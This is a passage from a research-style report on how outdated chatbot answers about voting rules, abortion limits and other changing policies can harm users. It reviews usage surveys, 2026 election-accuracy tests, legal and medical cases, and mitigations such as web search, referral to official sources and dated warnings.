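A tester also can't assume that every ban is left over from 2023. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026) describes two professors who used AI on opinion articles in August 2026. Ricardo Hausmann had it shorten an essay for the Financial Times, which forbids AI in the writing process. He said he hadn't known about the rule, and the newspaper added a note and began a review. Zvezdelina Stankova had it edit an article for the San Francisco Standard, which allows such help if a person takes responsibility for the text. A chatbot answer that newspapers don't allow this would have been correct for the Financial Times but not for the Standard.

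## What harm have outdated answers done?

Relying on an old voting deadline or abortion limit can do a person much more harm than breaking a newspaper's AI policy, which may lead to an embarrassing note on the author's article. An outdated answer causes this harm only if the person asks about a rule that has changed, gets the old rule, fails to notice, acts on it, and ends up worse off than they would have been with the current one. There is good evidence on the first two steps but much less on the other three.

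### How many people ask

About half of US adults were using chatbots by February 2026, and about a quarter used one every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults that June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, including 15% who used them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

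That 15% let a chatbot's answer influence what they do. The survey report does not cover how often they check the answer first. Of the people who used chatbots for health, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful, but an outdated answer can seem just as helpful as a current one. A 42-year-old woman who reads that having a mammogram is her own decision has no obvious reason to doubt it. John and colleagues asked Indian law students how often they checked AI answers, but law students, unlike most chatbot users, are trained to look up sources.

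Fewer people take voting questions to chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered US voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of voters said by late October that they had used one for election information. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible voters had used one around the 2024 general election, though its survey covered political information more broadly.

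Chat records also suggest that election questions are rare. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment in three US states, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) were about the November midterms. But people can also get AI answers from search engines. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the election-policy organisation States United, cites a Pew finding that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

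### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules are a good subject for measuring outdated answers because they differ by state, often change between elections, and can usually be checked against an official source.

Gardner (2026) published interim results from the largest test eight days before the election, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Gardner's group, Innovating for the Public Good, had commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features about 63 close races. The questions were popular Google searches, copied word for word. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers, most of them about candidates and campaigns.

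In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% got at least one fact wrong or gave an old version of it. In the same sample, 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or leave out a necessary step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. These figures include ordinary errors as well as outdated answers, so they are only an upper limit on the share that were outdated.

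The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counted the two separately. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models that could search the web 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers in June 2026. For each state, 15 questions were ones voters might ask, and the other five contained false or misleading claims about elections. They wrote an answer key for the voter questions from official sources, used a language model to flag possible errors, and then had seven analysts mark the answers by hand.

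Of the English answers to the voter questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but unclear or missing something important, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. About half of the clearly wrong answers were outdated. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest share of outdated English answers, at 20%. Outdated and otherwise wrong answers together made up 18% of the Spanish answers, compared with 12% of the English ones.

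ISD chose its states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a national test. It also asked each question only once per model and language, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

Other tests produced very different figures. In January and February 2026, States United found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Its first round, the previous autumn, found error rates of 8.2% and 6.9% in 497 responses about six states. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers contained at least one error.

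| Test | Subject | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Common voter questions in three states | 0% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections as a news topic | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voter questions in ten states, in English | 12% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | How to vote, in places with close races | 13.9% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread. States United asked about basics such as registration and election dates, while ISD also asked about details that had recently changed, such as how to fix a signature problem on a mail ballot. States United also did not count incomplete answers as errors, although ChatGPT left candidates out of 88.9% of its lists for governors' races.

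Some errors can't be clearly traced to outdated information. Wilkins describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT told a Missouri voter about a US Senate race that was not taking place. Missouri did elect a senator in 2024, so the answer may have been outdated or made up. When the chatbots in that test named a congressional district for an exact address, they were wrong 22% of the time. Several states had redrawn their districts in 2025, so old maps could explain some of these errors.

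### Is the testing realistic?

PBS reported that participants in an early 2024 workshop at Columbia University rated more than half of five models' election answers as inaccurate and 40% as harmful. Four of the five models gave answers stating that Nevadans had to register weeks before an election, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019. A Meta spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the findings were "meaningless" because the testers had used an interface for software developers rather than the finished chatbot people normally use.

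The same objection partly applies to ISD's study, which tested five of its six models through developer interfaces. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that these interfaces may lack safeguards that companies add to consumer products. The researchers tested the sixth model, Meta's Muse Spark, by typing questions into the Meta AI chatbot as a voter would. It scored lowest of the six, with 61% of its English answers accurate and complete.

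If each of the 8% who used a chatbot for election information asked one question about how to vote, and Gardner's 5.9% applied to all of them, roughly 5 voters in every 1,000 would have received an answer that could mislead them ($0.08 \times 0.059 \approx 0.005$). The real number could be lower, since many people ask only about candidates, or higher, since AI summaries reach people who never open a chatbot. Neither Gardner nor ISD followed any voters to see whether they cast a valid ballot.

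### What an old rule costs a voter

The cost of an outdated answer depends on how the rule changed. These are three of the outdated answers that ISD found:

| State | Outdated answer | Rule in June 2026 | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to fix a signature problem | Five calendar days | The voter is too late and the ballot doesn't count |
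| Pennsylvania | Officials can reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope is missing or wrong | A mistake in the date is not enough to reject it | The voter worries or asks for a new ballot |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness | The voter struggles to find a witness, and may give up |

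All the models except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a signature. Election Day was Tuesday, 3 November. The old rule would have given voters five business days, until Tuesday, 10 November, but the new rule gave them five calendar days, until Sunday, 8 November. A voter who relied on the old deadline and planned to fix their signature on Monday, 9 November, would have lost their vote.

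In Pennsylvania and Minnesota the old rules were stricter, so a voter who follows them still casts a valid ballot. Outdated answers harm voters there only if the extra trouble discourages them from voting.

An Arizona voter might still have heard the right date in time, because the county has to try to contact people whose signatures don't match. But the chatbot's answer would have given the voter little reason to check. De la Fuente and colleagues report that the models often gave definite answers about recently changed rules without mentioning that the rules might have changed.

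### A six-week limit, day by day

Kelly Baden of the Guttmacher Institute gave Salon a hypothetical example of how a wrong answer about abortion could cause harm by delaying care. Louisiana bans abortion, but a resident can travel to Florida or Georgia for one before six weeks of pregnancy. If a chatbot misleads her and she misses that limit, she has to travel farther and pay more.

Florida, for example, allowed abortion up to 15 weeks of pregnancy until the end of April 2024. Doctors count a pregnancy from the first day of the last period, so a woman with a regular cycle is already four weeks pregnant on the day she misses a period. Suppose that a woman in Louisiana gets a positive test a few days after that and asks a chatbot how long she has to get an abortion, and it gives her the old Florida limit.

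| Date in 2026 | Length of pregnancy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | | Her last period begins |
| 29 September | 4 weeks | Her next period is due |
| 2 October | 4 weeks, 3 days | She gets a positive test and asks the chatbot |
| 13 October | 6 weeks | Florida's current limit |
| 16 October | 6 weeks, 3 days | She gets paid and calls a Florida clinic |
| 15 December | 15 weeks | The limit the chatbot gave her |

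On 2 October she has 11 days left, and Florida requires two visits at least 24 hours apart. The chatbot's answer leads her to think she has more than ten weeks, so she waits until she can afford the trip. The clinic corrects the mistake when she calls, but she is already three days too late. She may still be able to get pills by mail from a state with a shield law, or travel to a state with a later limit, such as Illinois.

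If she had called on 2 October, the same outdated answer would have done no harm. An invented limit of 15 weeks would have harmed her just as much as an outdated one, so no one can tell from the outcome alone whether the limit was invented or outdated.

### The losses on record

Some of the best-documented harm from chatbot answers came from errors other than outdated information. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined the lawyers over court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In 2025, US doctors described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. Replacing salt with bromide was never sound dietary advice, so outdated training data doesn't explain this case.

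*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a wrong answer from the airline's website chatbot. It told Moffatt, a customer, that people travelling because of a death in the family could claim a reduced fare after buying their ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, so there is a record of the answer, the decision to rely on it and the loss. But the tribunal did not establish why the chatbot gave that answer. The chatbot could have repeated an earlier policy or been wrong from the start, and it may not have used a language model.

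Harm from an outdated answer would be hard to document even if it were common. Conversations with chatbots are private, and the doctors in the bromide case never saw what ChatGPT had told their patient. Drug companies must report serious side effects to US regulators, but chatbot developers have no similar duty to report a wrong answer about a voting deadline. The person harmed may also never find out what went wrong. An Arizona election office can record that a voter missed the deadline for fixing a signature, but it has no reason to ask whether a chatbot gave the voter the wrong date.

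Other causes are usually involved. The woman in the Florida example was also short of money, and a friend or an old web page could have given her the same wrong limit. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that people learned as much from chatbots as from searching the web. That result concerns political knowledge in general and may not hold for a rule that changed last month, but it suggests that people who avoid chatbots will not always be better informed.

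Invented citations are much easier to catch than outdated answers, because lawyers file them in court, where an opponent has a strong reason to look them up. The number of known cases therefore partly reflects how easy each kind of error is to spot, so it is a poor guide to which kind does more damage.

### Search, referral and warnings

Web search helps, but it did not prevent the outdated answers in ISD's test. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, probably because the model had not searched. Models that searched could still find an old page. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of the voter questions right, and de la Fuente and colleagues suspect current information was hard to find online. They advise election officials to remove or archive pages from past elections.

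A developer can also supply current rules directly. OpenAI announced on 20 October 2026, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, that ChatGPT was using voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials and monitors changes. This should reduce outdated answers about voting, but it won't affect answers about abortion or vaccines.

Referring people to an official source works even when the chatbot's own information is old, provided they follow the advice. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its responses to States United. The rate was 88.2% for questions about where to vote, which it could not answer without the voter's address, and 33.6% for the others. An outdated answer is most dangerous when it looks complete, but ChatGPT referred people to the official site much less often when it could give an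 answer of its own.

People seem to pay attention to some warnings. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. The experiment tested doubts attached to particular answers. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is probably less useful, because it appears beside both correct and incorrect answers.

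However, a model has trouble telling which of its answers to doubt. Elbadry and colleagues found that a model's confidence barely helps to identify facts that have changed since its cutoff. A warning that gives the date of the information avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to know that the rule has changed. A model could have told the woman in Louisiana, "My information about Florida's limit is from 2023 and may be out of date. Call a clinic today, because a shorter limit could leave you only a few days." If she had followed that advice on 2 October, she would have had 11 days to arrange both visits.
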